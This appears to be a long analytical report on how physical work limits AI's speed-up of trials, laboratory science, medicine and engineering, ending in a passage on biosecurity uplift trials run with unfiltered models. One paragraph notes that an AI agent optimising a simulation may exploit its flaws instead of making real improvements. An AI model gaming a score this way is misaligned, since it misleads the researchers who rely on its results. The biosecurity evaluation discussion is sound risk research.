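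The trial with d = 0.25 needs 512 patients. If 20 hospitals each recruit one patient a month, recruitment takes almost 26 months. If doctors must follow every patient for a year, the last results arrive after about 38 months. Adding 20 more hospitals would save 13 months, but no number of hospitals shortens the year of follow-up. If planning the trial and writing it up take another six months at a desk, an AI that did all of that overnight would cut the total from 44 months to 38. The numbers are invented, but they show why faster desk work has little effect on the length of a trial.

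AI might help indirectly, for example by finding suitable patients in hospital records. It could also make recruitment harder. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if AI finds treatments tailored to ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to draw on, and many trials already stop early because they can't recruit enough.

### Can better ideas reduce the number of experiments?

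King is much more optimistic than Tomašev and colleagues about automating science. He argues that AI can already automate every component of science, and that the remaining problem is to connect these components to each other and to automated laboratories. King built two early "robot scientists", Adam and Eve, so he knows the practical difficulties but is hardly neutral. He also concedes that people are still better at physical work that needs flexibility and tacit experimental skill.

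AI could greatly speed up laboratory research even if each experiment takes as long as before, because better ideas could mean fewer experiments. Suppose each candidate material takes a week to make and test, and one in 100 works. A laboratory that tests them one at a time will need 100 tests on average to find one that works, which takes almost two years. If better predictions raise the success rate to one in ten, the average falls to ten weeks.

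The strongest example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Its database has more than 200 million predicted structures, far more than laboratories could have measured. A biologist who needs only a reasonable idea of a protein's shape can now often look it up. But AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and few other fields have such a large and consistent record.

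Tomašev and colleagues agree that simulations and old data are useful for filtering ideas, but deny that either can replace the final test. Hospital records, for instance, show what happened to patients who took a drug, but doctors may have given it mostly to the healthier ones. Simulations are simplified, so an AI agent searching for a high score may find a flaw in the simulation instead of a real improvement. This problem matters more as agents get better at searching.

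There is little evidence that careful planning saves bench work. In the Pearson Lab poll, neuroscientists who spent a larger share of their time on design spent a smaller share on collecting data, with a correlation of −0.38. The blog post suggests that better design may save time later. But people who spent more of their time collecting data also spent less on writing and peer review, by similar amounts, so the correlation may only reflect a few people who spend most of their time collecting.

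Much of the disagreement is about whether a project's physical time goes to many failed attempts or to one long test. Better ideas can prevent many failed attempts, but they do much less to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year, or an experiment on a mouse that takes six months to train, because even a perfect idea needs at least one test. Drug development has both problems. Choosing better molecules would spare companies many failed trials and produce more drugs for the same money, but the average successful drug might still take almost as long to reach patients.

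Scientists cut off from new data by the 2020 closures stayed productive for a while because they had old data to write up. This was before AI could do much of the work. AI that analyses and writes faster would use up such a backlog sooner, but it would also find more in the same data. Nobody has measured how much remains to be found.

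## How much medical work can be done at a distance?

By Dingel and Neiman's labels, only about 5 percent of healthcare practitioners could do their whole job from home, the lowest share for any expert group. Doctors spend much of the day on records, messages and conversation, which don't obviously require a clinic, but they do this work in short stretches between moments when somebody has to be with the patient.

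### Where a doctor's day goes

*National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the screen time of 200,081 American doctors who saw outpatients between November 2021 and April 2022. All of them used Epic's medical record software, which logged a doctor as active only if she had used the mouse or keyboard in the past five seconds. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the average doctor spent 5.8 hours active in the records, including 2.3 hours writing notes and 1.1 reading charts.

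Of the 5.8 hours doctors spent in the records, about 3.4 were during clinic hours, 1.2 before or after clinic, and 1.3 on days without appointments. Adding the out-of-hours work to the eight scheduled hours gives about 10.5 hours, so doctors spent 55 percent of their working time in the records. Specialists who work with their hands spent much less time there. Per eight scheduled hours, anaesthesiologists spent 2.5 hours in the records and orthopaedic surgeons 3.3, compared with 7.3 for primary care doctors.

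The logs don't record whether a patient was in the room, so it is hard to tell how much of this screen time could move out of the clinic. The out-of-hours part, 24 percent of the 10.5 hours, clearly could, and many doctors presumably do it at home already. Healthcare practitioners in the 2020 survey by Adams-Prassl and colleagues said they could do 25 percent of their tasks from home, but that group included nurses and technicians, so the similarity to the 24 percent may be a coincidence.

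A newer analysis, *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity* (2026), found that 218,610 doctors spent less time in the records, at 199 minutes (about 3.3 hours) per scheduled day. Many clinic days are shorter than eight hours, which probably explains some of the difference.

Logs also leave out everything doctors do away from the screen. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) had an observer follow 20 emergency doctors at a busy city hospital for one shift each in 2019, before AI tools for drafting notes were common. The typical doctor spent 34 percent of the shift at the computer, 27 percent with patients, 16 percent talking to staff and 9.5 percent on the phone. Procedures took 0.4 percent.

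The figure for procedures is surely too low. The observer waited outside patients' rooms and counted all time inside as time with the patient, so stitching a wound there would have counted toward the 27 percent. Even so, the doctors spent roughly 60 percent of the shift on computer work, calls and conversations with staff.

An emergency doctor still couldn't do 60 percent of the job from home. No doctor in the study stayed with a patient for more than 22 minutes at a stretch, and all of them switched constantly between the screen, the staff and the bedside. A doctor may examine a patient, order a scan, ask the nurse for news and then return to the patient. Ordering the scan and asking for news are desk tasks, but she has to be on site for the bedside work before and after them, so a hospital could move them off site only by giving them to someone else.

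### Video visits before, during and after 2020

Telehealth, which here mostly means appointments by video or telephone, is the best real-world test of how much care can be given at a distance. *Patient-Facing Telehealth* (Kane, 2025) cites national figures from a large records vendor. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 46 million outpatient visits at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia-area hospital system. Two narrower sources cover very different fields: *Assessing service usage and protective factors in a pediatric psychiatry clinic* and *From Surge to Stability*, which counts 1.5 million visits to surgical specialties.

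| Visits | Before the pandemic | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records vendor, all visits | Under 1% (2019) | 31.2% (spring 2020) | 5.8% (summer 2023) |
| Penn Medicine, outpatients | 0.7% (2019) | 17% (April 2020) | 4.0% (2024, to September) |
| One child psychiatry clinic | 7% (to February 2020) | 100% (March 2020) | 48.2% (September 2022) |
| Six surgical specialties | Not counted | 6.1% (2020, from July) | 3.7% (July 2024) |

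Penn's peak is lower than the national one, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues left out telephone-only visits. In both sources, remote visits have settled at around one visit in 20. In primary care, the rate has been steady at 6 to 7 percent since mid-2023 (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026, *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized*).

The differences between specialties are much larger than the changes since 2022. The American Hospital Association's *5 Key Telehealth Insights* (2026) lists telehealth rates for December 2025: 28.2 percent in mental health, 11.4 percent in endocrinology, 9.4 percent in obstetrics and 2.3 percent in urgent care. Endocrinologists treat diabetes and other hormone problems, and often need a patient's test results more than they need to see the patient in person. In orthopaedics, 98.8 percent of visits between 2020 and 2024 were in person. Only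 3.7 percent of dermatologists do more than a fifth of their visits remotely, according to the American Medical Association's *New data details how telehealth use varies by physician specialty*, although dermatology might seem to suit a camera. Among psychiatrists, the share is 68.2 percent, according to Kane.

The child psychiatry clinic is the clearest case of care that can be done entirely at a distance. It was seeing every patient remotely by 17 March 2020, and its visits rose by 28 percent the following year, so it can't simply have cancelled the patients who were hard to treat by video. More than half of its visits were in person again by September 2022, evidently because patients, families or staff preferred that or thought it worked better.

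For other fields, emergencies give a rough idea of how much care can be done remotely at most. *Maintaining ambulatory care capacity through telemedicine during wartime* compares one hospital's outpatient visits on 13–24 June 2025, during a war, with the same days in 2024. In-person visits fell by about 19,400 and remote visits rose by about 6,100, replacing roughly 30 percent of the lost visits. Remote visits were 18 percent of the visits that took place, but only 14 percent of the total for the same days in 2024. In an emergency, hospitals postpone visits that can't be done remotely, which inflates the remote share of those that remain. The 31 percent peak in 2020 is probably inflated for the same reason.

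All these figures count visits and don't show how patients fared. A video call that ends with the doctor asking the patient to come in still counts as a remote visit, so the share of care that doctors complete at a distance must be somewhat lower than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a remote visit were less than half as high for new patients as for returning ones, after allowing for other differences. Doctors seem to prefer to examine new patients in person and use remote visits for follow-up.

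Visit counts also leave out most remote contact. NYU Langone's *Digital Health Tools Are Reshaping Healthcare* reports 146 million telehealth visits in Epic's records, along with 1.59 billion telephone calls and 3.25 billion messages from providers to patients. Dorry Segev, one of the researchers, thinks this work adds to traditional care rather than replacing it. If he is right, the share of medical work done at a desk can grow while hours at the bedside stay the same.

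### Rules that require a visit

Some patients have had to travel because of the law, even when the doctor didn't need to touch them. In the United States, the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires an in-person evaluation before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, such as Adderall for attention disorders or Xanax for anxiety. The government suspended this requirement during the pandemic and then repeatedly extended the suspension.

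The Drug Enforcement Administration's permanent replacement, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Doctors who obtain a special registration will be able to prescribe most controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. Only psychiatrists, hospice doctors and certain other specialists will qualify to do this for the most tightly controlled group of prescription drugs, which includes Adderall. The agency dropped an earlier proposal that doctors write half of their prescriptions for this group in person (Bettelheim and Owens, *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap*, 2026).

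In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), a Las Vegas psychiatrist said that a patient in rural Nevada might otherwise have faced a six-hour drive to continue treatment. The DEA has reason for caution, since some people obtain these drugs to misuse or sell them. But a legal requirement for an in-person visit can change overnight, while a broken wrist still has to be set in person.

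Payment rules also affect how much medical work is done at a distance. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has extended many of its pandemic-era telehealth allowances to the end of 2027 and postponed until 2029 a plan to stop paying for remote monitoring by outside companies, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*. Permissions that keep expiring make it hard for a company to build a service.

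Payment rules can't explain most of the gap between what doctors could do remotely and what they do. Kane found that services Medicare would pay for by telehealth made up 52.7 percent of its 2024 spending on doctors' services, but doctors billed just 3.7 percent of that as telehealth, or about 2 percent of the total. Psychiatrists billed 31.2 percent. Kane also asked doctors in specialties suited to remote visits why their practices offered none. Sixty percent said the practice's doctors preferred to treat patients in person, and 25 percent mentioned poor payment. The survey doesn't show whether that preference comes from habit or from seeing things in person that a camera misses.

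The list of services Medicare pays for at a distance is a poor guide to which medical work can be done that way. Services on the list account for 91.5 percent of spending on emergency doctors, who seldom work remotely, but 4.4 percent of spending on radiologists, whose main work, reading scans, is probably the easiest in medicine to do remotely. Nearly all of the spending on the list is for consultations and similar visits, so reading a scan from home isn't included.

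### What happens beside the patient

Stroke treatment involves most of medicine's physical steps within about half an hour. In the most common kind of stroke, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. A drug can dissolve the clot, but only within about 4.5 hours and only after a scan has ruled out bleeding. *Prehospital thrombolytic treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (Ingebrigtsen, Steffensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem at a small medical centre in northern Norway, 170 kilometres from the specialist hospital, or two and a half to three hours by ambulance. The centre had a CT scanner, but nobody there to run it at night.

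A radiographer at the specialist hospital can operate the scanner remotely while watching the room on camera. A radiologist there reads the images, and a stroke doctor watches the examination by video and, with a senior colleague, decides on treatment. Everything else happens on site. Paramedics test the patient's strength and speech and put in two drip lines. A nurse positions the patient in the scanner, tests a blood sample and gives the drug. Staff must also be ready for an allergic reaction or bleeding in the brain.

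In simulations, 22 teams went through this twice. They took 9 to 19 minutes from the patient's arrival to the first dose, and the average fell from 15 minutes in the first round to 11 in the second. The paramedics' stroke severity scores matched the script in 42 of 44 runs. The drills involved no real patients and no complications, so they show that the routine is workable but not whether people recover better. To move expertise off site, the hospital had to train 34 radiographers, about 30 nurses and 50 paramedics for a district where perhaps ten patients a year would get the drug.

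Surgery, births and most nursing cannot be split in a similar way. In Penn's records, nursing services had the lowest rate of remote visits. On a ward, somebody has to wash, turn and feed patients and give them their medicines at all hours. The United States has several registered nurses for every doctor, which is a large part of why the healthcare group scores so low in the job surveys even though doctors spend half the day at screens.

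### Reading scans from elsewhere

Scans are digital files, so radiologists could work remotely long before the pandemic. *Technical requirements and optimization strategies for home-based teleradiology workstations* cites a survey in which 85.6 percent of American radiologists had done some remote reading by 2019. Over half of them kept working remotely after pandemic restrictions eased.

But some radiologists also treat patients, using live images to guide their instruments. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* notes that they have to be on site, and that differences in state law can limit where other radiologists may work. In *Breast Remote Reading*, a survey of 424 breast radiologists, only 5 percent worked entirely remotely, although 57 percent wanted more remote reading.

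Technologists can also help make the images from a distance. *Initial experience with remote MRI scanning support in an oncology focused practice* (Walker, Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 MRI scans at outpatient clinics belonging to a Texas cancer centre, for which senior technologists at the main hospital gave advice or ran the scanner themselves. Routine brain scans took 31.0 minutes, compared with 29.5 at the main hospital. Connection faults and similar problems delayed four of the 120 scans. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out a real slowdown.

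Having a distant colleague run the scanner let the clinics do complicated scans that their own staff had not learned. They still needed a technologist on site to look after the patient, work the contrast dye injector and keep the scan safe, but that person could prepare for the next patient during the scan.

### Watching intensive care from elsewhere

Remote intensive care has better evidence on outcomes than most of telehealth because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, the plan for a new trial, describes remote intensive care as a service in which specialists in another building watch patients' vital signs, lead daily rounds by video and give second opinions, while the staff on the unit do all the physical work.

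An early study, *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* (2013), found a large drop in intensive care deaths, from 7.9 to 3.8 percent of patients, after a remote service began. Deaths in the hospital as a whole fell only from 8.8 to 6.9 percent, a difference that could be chance. If the hospital figure includes the deaths in intensive care, as it normally would, deaths after patients left the unit rose from about 0.9 to 3.1 percent. The unit may have been moving some very sick patients out sooner. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the remote service from other improvements in the same period.

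Trials that randomly assign whole units to remote support or ordinary care avoid much of this problem. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 controlled studies, three of them randomised this way. Two of the three found no clear difference in intensive care deaths, and one favoured ordinary care. The largest, with 15,230 patients, found no clear difference in length of stay either. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on deaths as very low. Many of the 26 studies barely describe ordinary care, so remote support might still help a unit without its own specialist.

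### AI that advises but cannot touch

Like a remote specialist, an AI system that reads scans or suggests a diagnosis depends on people on site to collect information and act on its advice. The record of remote specialists is therefore a reasonable guide to how much such a system could change, at least until robots do some of the physical work.

The desk work that AI can take over may be a small part of a specialist's job. Reading screening mammograms, a standard example of a task for AI, took 1,177 working days at Norway's 16 breast centres in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. That was 9 percent of the 12,726 days available, and the share ranged from 5 to 21 percent between centres. AI that read every screening mammogram perfectly would free about 6.5 of Norway's 70.7 posts for breast radiologists.

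Eliminating note-writing could save more time. In the American logs, notes took 2.3 of the roughly 10.5 hours, so a doctor who no longer had to write them could in principle see about 28 percent more patients in the same time. The real gain would be smaller, because doctors write some notes while talking to patients, and extra patients also need rooms and nurses.

In the Norwegian stroke project, AI could conceivably do the jobs of the radiographer, the radiologist and the stroke doctor, but that would take at most a few minutes off an 11-minute routine. Having a scanner and trained staff near the patient saves far more time, because it avoids a drive of two and a half hours or more. AI could help far more where there is no stroke doctor to call, as in many poorer countries, provided there is a scanner and a nurse.

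In the intensive care trials, though, advice from remote human specialists made no clear difference to survival. Advice helps only when the people on site lack it and have the time, staff and equipment to follow it. Better advice from AI would be limited in the same way on a ward that is short of nurses.

Bettelheim and Owens describe a U.S. Medicare roadmap from November 2026 that proposes paying for results when AI helps with chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, which are mostly conversation and data. They add that such payments could make AI the first point of contact in some settings. That would be difficult because nobody would have examined the patient yet, and the AI would have to work out from a description alone who needs an examination.

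## How much engineering can be done from a desk?

Engineers can often go weeks without going near the thing they are working on, which few doctors can do. American civil engineers spend 81.5 percent of the workday sitting, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civil engineers*, and mechanical engineers spend 74.2 percent. But somebody still has to build, test and repair the bridge or engine. Outside software, those steps often determine when a project finishes.

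### From requirements to repair

The table follows a typical product or structure. Commissioning means starting up finished equipment and checking it before regular use.

| Stage | What needs only a computer | What needs hardware, a site or a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Writing specifications, checking rules, estimating costs | Seeing the site, if the records are missing or wrong |
| Design | Calculations, drawings, parts lists | Almost nothing |
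| Simulation | Running the models | Measurements to check the models against |
| Prototype | Sending files to a workshop | Making and assembling the parts |
| Testing | Planning tests, analysing results | Running or loading the product until it passes or breaks |
| Certification | Reports, and any analysis the regulator accepts | Tests that an inspector watches, factory visits |
| Manufacture or construction | Scheduling, ordering, programs for machines | Nearly everything else |
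| Commissioning | Reading instruments, adjusting some settings | Starting equipment step by step, fixing faults |
| Repair | Diagnosis from data | Opening the thing up and replacing parts |

AI agents have had some success with small freelance design projects, and design is the stage of engineering that depends least on anything physical. The later stages are harder to do from a desk, partly because they involve checking for faults that a design file doesn't show. Under the American code for pressure vessels, for example, the maker of a new tank typically fills it with water at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure while an independent inspector looks for leaks. An engineer has already calculated that the tank will hold, so the test is meant to catch a bad weld.

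Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Concrete hardens for weeks, and engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days, so a builder can't be certain that a batch is strong enough until then. Tests at seven days give a fair indication, and most builders keep building while they wait.

### How engineers spend their time

The O\*NET ratings below show how much the branches differ in the importance that workers give to three activities, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 75 means "very important".

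| Branch | Working with computers | Inspecting equipment, structures or materials | Handling and moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 90 | 27 | 5 |
| Electrical | 98 | Below 57 | Below 57 |
| Mechanical | 93 | 65 | 28 |
| Chemical | 88 | 65 | 21 |
| Civil | 78 | 76 | 14 |

The software, mechanical and chemical figures come from O\*NET OnLine's *Software Developers*, *Mechanical Engineers* and *Chemical Engineers*. The others come from copies of O\*NET data. *Civil Engineers* and *Electrical Engineers* on Virginia Career VIEW, a state careers service, use slightly older releases and list only the higher-rated activities. The figure of 14 for handling objects comes from *Civil Engineers* on Resumeship, a CV-writing site.

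Civil engineers have the highest rating for inspecting but a low one for handling objects. Their physical work is mostly going somewhere to look at something, so task labels based on touch could miss it.

Inspection also makes civil engineers fail Dingel and Neiman's test, which excludes any occupation whose workers rate inspecting as very important. Civil engineers' rating of 76.25 is about one point over the cut-off, while mechanical engineers' rating of 65 is well below it. If the ratings were similar in 2020, this may be another reason Dingel and Neiman's two methods disagreed about engineering.

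Employers' practice is the reverse of what the test would predict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 85.3 percent of civil engineers had telework in their jobs in 2024. For mechanical engineers, its *Mechanical engineers* gives 39.9 percent in 2025. The 2025 question was whether the employer "routinely" allows telework, which may be stricter, but wording can hardly explain a gap that large. A likelier reason is that civil engineers' projects are away from the office, so they can work anywhere between site visits, while a mechanical engineer's prototype is usually in the same building as the office.

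Site visits are still common. In 2023, 78.2 percent of civil engineers had some exposure to the outdoors at work, and about a third sometimes had to crouch, kneel or stoop.

Telework among mechanical engineers has roughly doubled from 18.5 percent in 2022, while the share of the day they spend sitting fell slightly over the same period, from 78.8 to 74.2 percent. The increase in telework seems to come more from changes in employers' rules than from changes in the work.

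Reading the task statements gives a similar result. O\*NET OnLine lists 17 tasks for civil engineers. Ten, such as calculating loads and estimating costs, need only a computer. Five need someone at a site or in a laboratory: managing construction, inspecting progress, surveying, testing soil and materials, and using drones. The other two, studying traffic or environmental conditions and cleaning up contaminated sites, could fit in either group. If every task counts equally, 59 to 71 percent can be done from a computer, though another reader might well classify one or two tasks differently.

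Electrical engineers' tasks involve even less travel. Transfer Virginia's *Electrical Engineers*, another copy of O\*NET data, lists inspecting finished installations as only a supplemental task. Another is to "conduct field surveys or study maps" and other data to find problems in a power system. Someone could do that task entirely on site or entirely at a desk, so a yes-or-no label for whether it is desk work means little.

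Chemical engineers work closer to the hardware. About two-thirds of them wear protective equipment at least once a week, and their tasks include testing processes in a pilot plant, a small version of the full-scale plant. O\*NET recently added the task of adapting laboratory processes to commercial production. That work often goes wrong in ways that a small test doesn't reveal, because a large tank mixes and loses heat differently from a flask.

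Engineers can sit so much partly because technicians do the hands-on work. Mechanical engineering technicians rate inspecting at 79 and handling objects at about 50, both well above the engineers' ratings. Virginia Career VIEW's *Mechanical Engineering Technologists and Technicians* says they set up prototypes, run the test equipment and fit instruments for car crash tests. A high desk share for engineers is therefore weak evidence of how much of a whole project can be done from a desk.

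Published time studies are of limited help here because they mostly examine how engineers find and share information, which can happen equally well in a meeting or beside a test rig. Allard, Levine and Tenopir (2009) watched 103 engineers at six high-tech firms in the United States and India for a day each, and found that they spent about a quarter of it on "some type of information event". Other studies have used work sampling, in which people record what they are doing at intervals. They include Robinson's *The Development and Piloting of a Novel Methodology*, a pilot study of designers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and *Analysis of Information Behaviour in Product Development Context* by Škec, Štorga and Antonić (2016).

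Engineers and architects told Adams-Prassl and colleagues in 2020 that they could do about 55 percent of their tasks from home. The sitting figures suggest that 75 to 80 percent of the working day resembles desk work, but some of that sitting takes place in control rooms and site offices. The share of engineers' time that needs only a computer is probably between these two estimates, a rough range but the best available.

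### Why software is different

Some branches of engineering can't be done entirely from a computer, even if the engineers use one all day. Electrical engineers rate computers higher than software developers do, but what they design eventually has to be built as a circuit board or a power line. A software developer's design is already the product, so she can build it, test it and send it to users from the same machine, and each copy costs almost nothing.

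Mistakes are usually easier to correct in software than in physical parts. A failed software test may take a few minutes, so developers run thousands of tests a day and often release a product that they expect to correct later. A mechanical engineer who finds a fault in a casting has to order another one. In O\*NET's surveys, 95 percent of software developers say they sit almost continually, and 83 percent say the speed of equipment doesn't matter at all to the pace of their work.

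The exception does not cover programs that control something physical. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing said in May 2019 that it had finished revising the program, but the FAA did not let the aircraft carry passengers again until November 2020, 18 months later. Its certification flights took only three days. Much of the remaining time went on showing that the aircraft was safe, which included reviewing the new program, fixing other problems the review found and deciding how to retrain pilots.

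### When tests and sites set the pace

Boeing's 787 shows how much work can remain after the drawings are done. Boeing designed the airliner on computers and planned to fly it at the end of June 2009, already almost two years late because of problems with suppliers and assembly. Then a ground test that bent the wings showed that the join between wing and body needed reinforcing, and the first flight slipped to 15 December. Flight tests and certification took another 20 months, until August 2011. An electrical fire on a test flight stopped the programme for about six weeks of that time while Boeing redesigned the faulty equipment.

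Engineers can correct a chip's design at a desk, but manufacturing the corrected chip takes weeks or months. On 31 January 2011 Intel announced that a new support chip could slowly lose its connection to disk drives. The cause was one unneeded transistor, and disconnecting it required only a tiny change to a design file. Intel expected the first corrected chips in late February and full supply in April, and estimated the cost at about $1 billion in repairs and lost sales. This correction was relatively quick because it affected only the wiring, which factories add late in the process. A new design on blank silicon typically takes around three months to come out of the factory, and correcting a serious fault found then takes about another three months.

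The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia share a design, so they are a good test of whether practice speeds up a start-up. Workers began loading fuel into Unit 3 in October 2022, and it entered commercial service nine and a half months later, on 31 July 2023. Unit 4 took about eight and a half months, from August 2023 to 29 April 2024, only about a month less, although the staff had just started up Unit 3. Operators raise a new reactor's power in steps and check the equipment at each one. At Unit 3 they found a cooling pipe that vibrated too much and had to be braced, and at Unit 4 they had to replace a faulty coolant pump. Fuel loading came about nine years after construction began, so even an instant start-up would have made little difference to the length of the project.

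In all three cases, a physical test or the first users found the fault, and somebody then had to change the hardware. But engineers spent part of each delay at their desks working out what had gone wrong, and faster analysis would have helped.

### Where regulators accept a simulation

Regulators sometimes accept a model in place of a test. Aircraft seats have to protect passengers in a crash, and seat makers normally prove this by strapping a dummy into a seat on a sled and stopping the sled with up to 16 times the force of gravity. In 2003 the FAA published guidance on using computer models for some of these tests. The maker first has to show that its model reproduces the results of real tests. It can then use the model to get approval for changes to a seat that has already passed on the sled, or to find which version of a seat protects passengers least and test only that version.

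In 2008 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin systems. These systems have a glucose sensor, a pump, and a program that decides the dose, which developers used to try on animals before people. The simulator contains 300 virtual patients (adults, adolescents and children) whose responses to food and insulin are based on measurements of real people. Developers still had to run trials in people, where problems can arise such as a sensor falling off or someone miscounting the carbohydrates in a meal.

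Both models rely on many physical measurements, and both deal with something close to what engineers had already measured. The 787, by contrast, was the first large airliner with a body and wings made mostly of carbon-fibre composite, so engineers had less experience against which to check their calculations for the wing join.

More often, simulation reduces the number of physical tests but doesn't replace the final ones. Boeing reportedly tried 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787. This saved many models and a lot of tunnel time, but the 787 still needed 20 months of flight tests and certification.

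### Inspecting from a distance

Drones have moved some inspection towards the desk. O\*NET now lists the use of drones for surveying and inspection among civil engineers' tasks. O\*NET OnLine's *Civil Engineering Technologists and Technicians* lists operating them as a new task, which suggests that technicians fly the drones on site while engineers study the pictures elsewhere. The pilot can't always work remotely. The FAA's standard 2016 rules for small commercial drones required the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight unless the operator had a waiver.

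Drones replace scaffolding and rope work better than they replace inspectors. A camera can photograph a crack in concrete, but inspectors also tap concrete with a hammer and listen for a hollow sound, which means a layer has come loose underneath. American bridge rules generally call for an inspection every two years. If the failure of a single steel part could bring a bridge down, an inspector has to examine that part from within arm's length. Construction and building inspectors, who make visits like these, rate inspecting at 82 in O\*NET OnLine's *Construction and Building Inspectors*.

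Permanent sensors have a similar limit. A strain gauge can report every minute that part of a bridge is stretching more than usual, and an engineer hundreds of miles away can decide to close the road. But somebody still has to install the gauge, replace it when it fails, and check on site whether an unusual reading comes from a problem with the steel or with the gauge. Robots may eventually take over some of those visits.

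In May 2021 an inspector on the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis found a steel beam that had cracked almost all the way through. The authorities closed the bridge for nearly three months. Arkansas's transportation department then discovered that a drone video from 2019 showed the damage, but nobody had noticed it. Its inspector had also missed the crack in 2019 and 2020. AI that checked every frame of the video might have caught it two years earlier, with no new visit to the bridge. Repairing it would still have required a crew, new steel plates and a road closure.

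## What does biosecurity research show about the gap between information and laboratory results?

Physical work delays useful results in science, medicine and engineering, but in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, the same delay can protect people. A chatbot can explain in seconds what used to require a specialist, but someone who wants to cause harm still has to get materials and do skilled laboratory work. If that work stops nearly everyone, expert information from AI adds little danger. If AI also helps people do the work, governments and AI companies have to rely more on other safeguards.

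### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

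The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no other instruction. Their five tasks were proxies for work that worries biosecurity experts, and the main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Very few people completed the core set, only four in the AI group and five in the internet group. The table compares those completion rates with what people had expected.

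| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the study gives only a rough estimate of AI's effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent. The result makes the 40 percent success rate that the planners assumed very unlikely, but AI could still have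 doubled a low rate.

Pooling the results of all five tasks suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further before stopping. That looks like a modest benefit, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers decided to pool the tasks only after seeing how few people had finished.

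The trial may make the work look too easy, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It may also understate what AI can do, because participants had only four hours of training in using it and only eight weeks to learn laboratory work.

By week eight, participants with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in week two, while those without it had become more confident that it would have helped them.

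### High scores on a computer

AI does far better on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to one of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices who did biology tasks entirely on a computer. Those with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares this study with the laboratory trial, reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

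The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A large gain in knowledge can double the success rate in a laboratory without producing a statistically significant result. In an invented example, a project needs a correct plan and then careful handwork, and AI raises a novice's chance of a correct plan from 40 to 80 percent. If the chance of doing the handwork well stays at 10 percent, the share of people who succeed rises from 4 to 8 percent. In a trial of this size, that means about three people in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be luck.

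Still, the pooled estimate makes it unlikely that a fourfold gain carried over fully to the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the facts that matter. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Time may also matter, because someone with only the internet may not find in an hour what a chatbot supplies at once, but often will in eight weeks.

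Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They read participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on work that needed no laboratory skill. Some participants who seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill had been following a faulty plan.

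Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect. That is reasonable, but they compared the models' advice, not people's laboratory results. They also accept that nobody can tell how many of the misled participants would have succeeded with correct advice.

### Skill that instructions leave out

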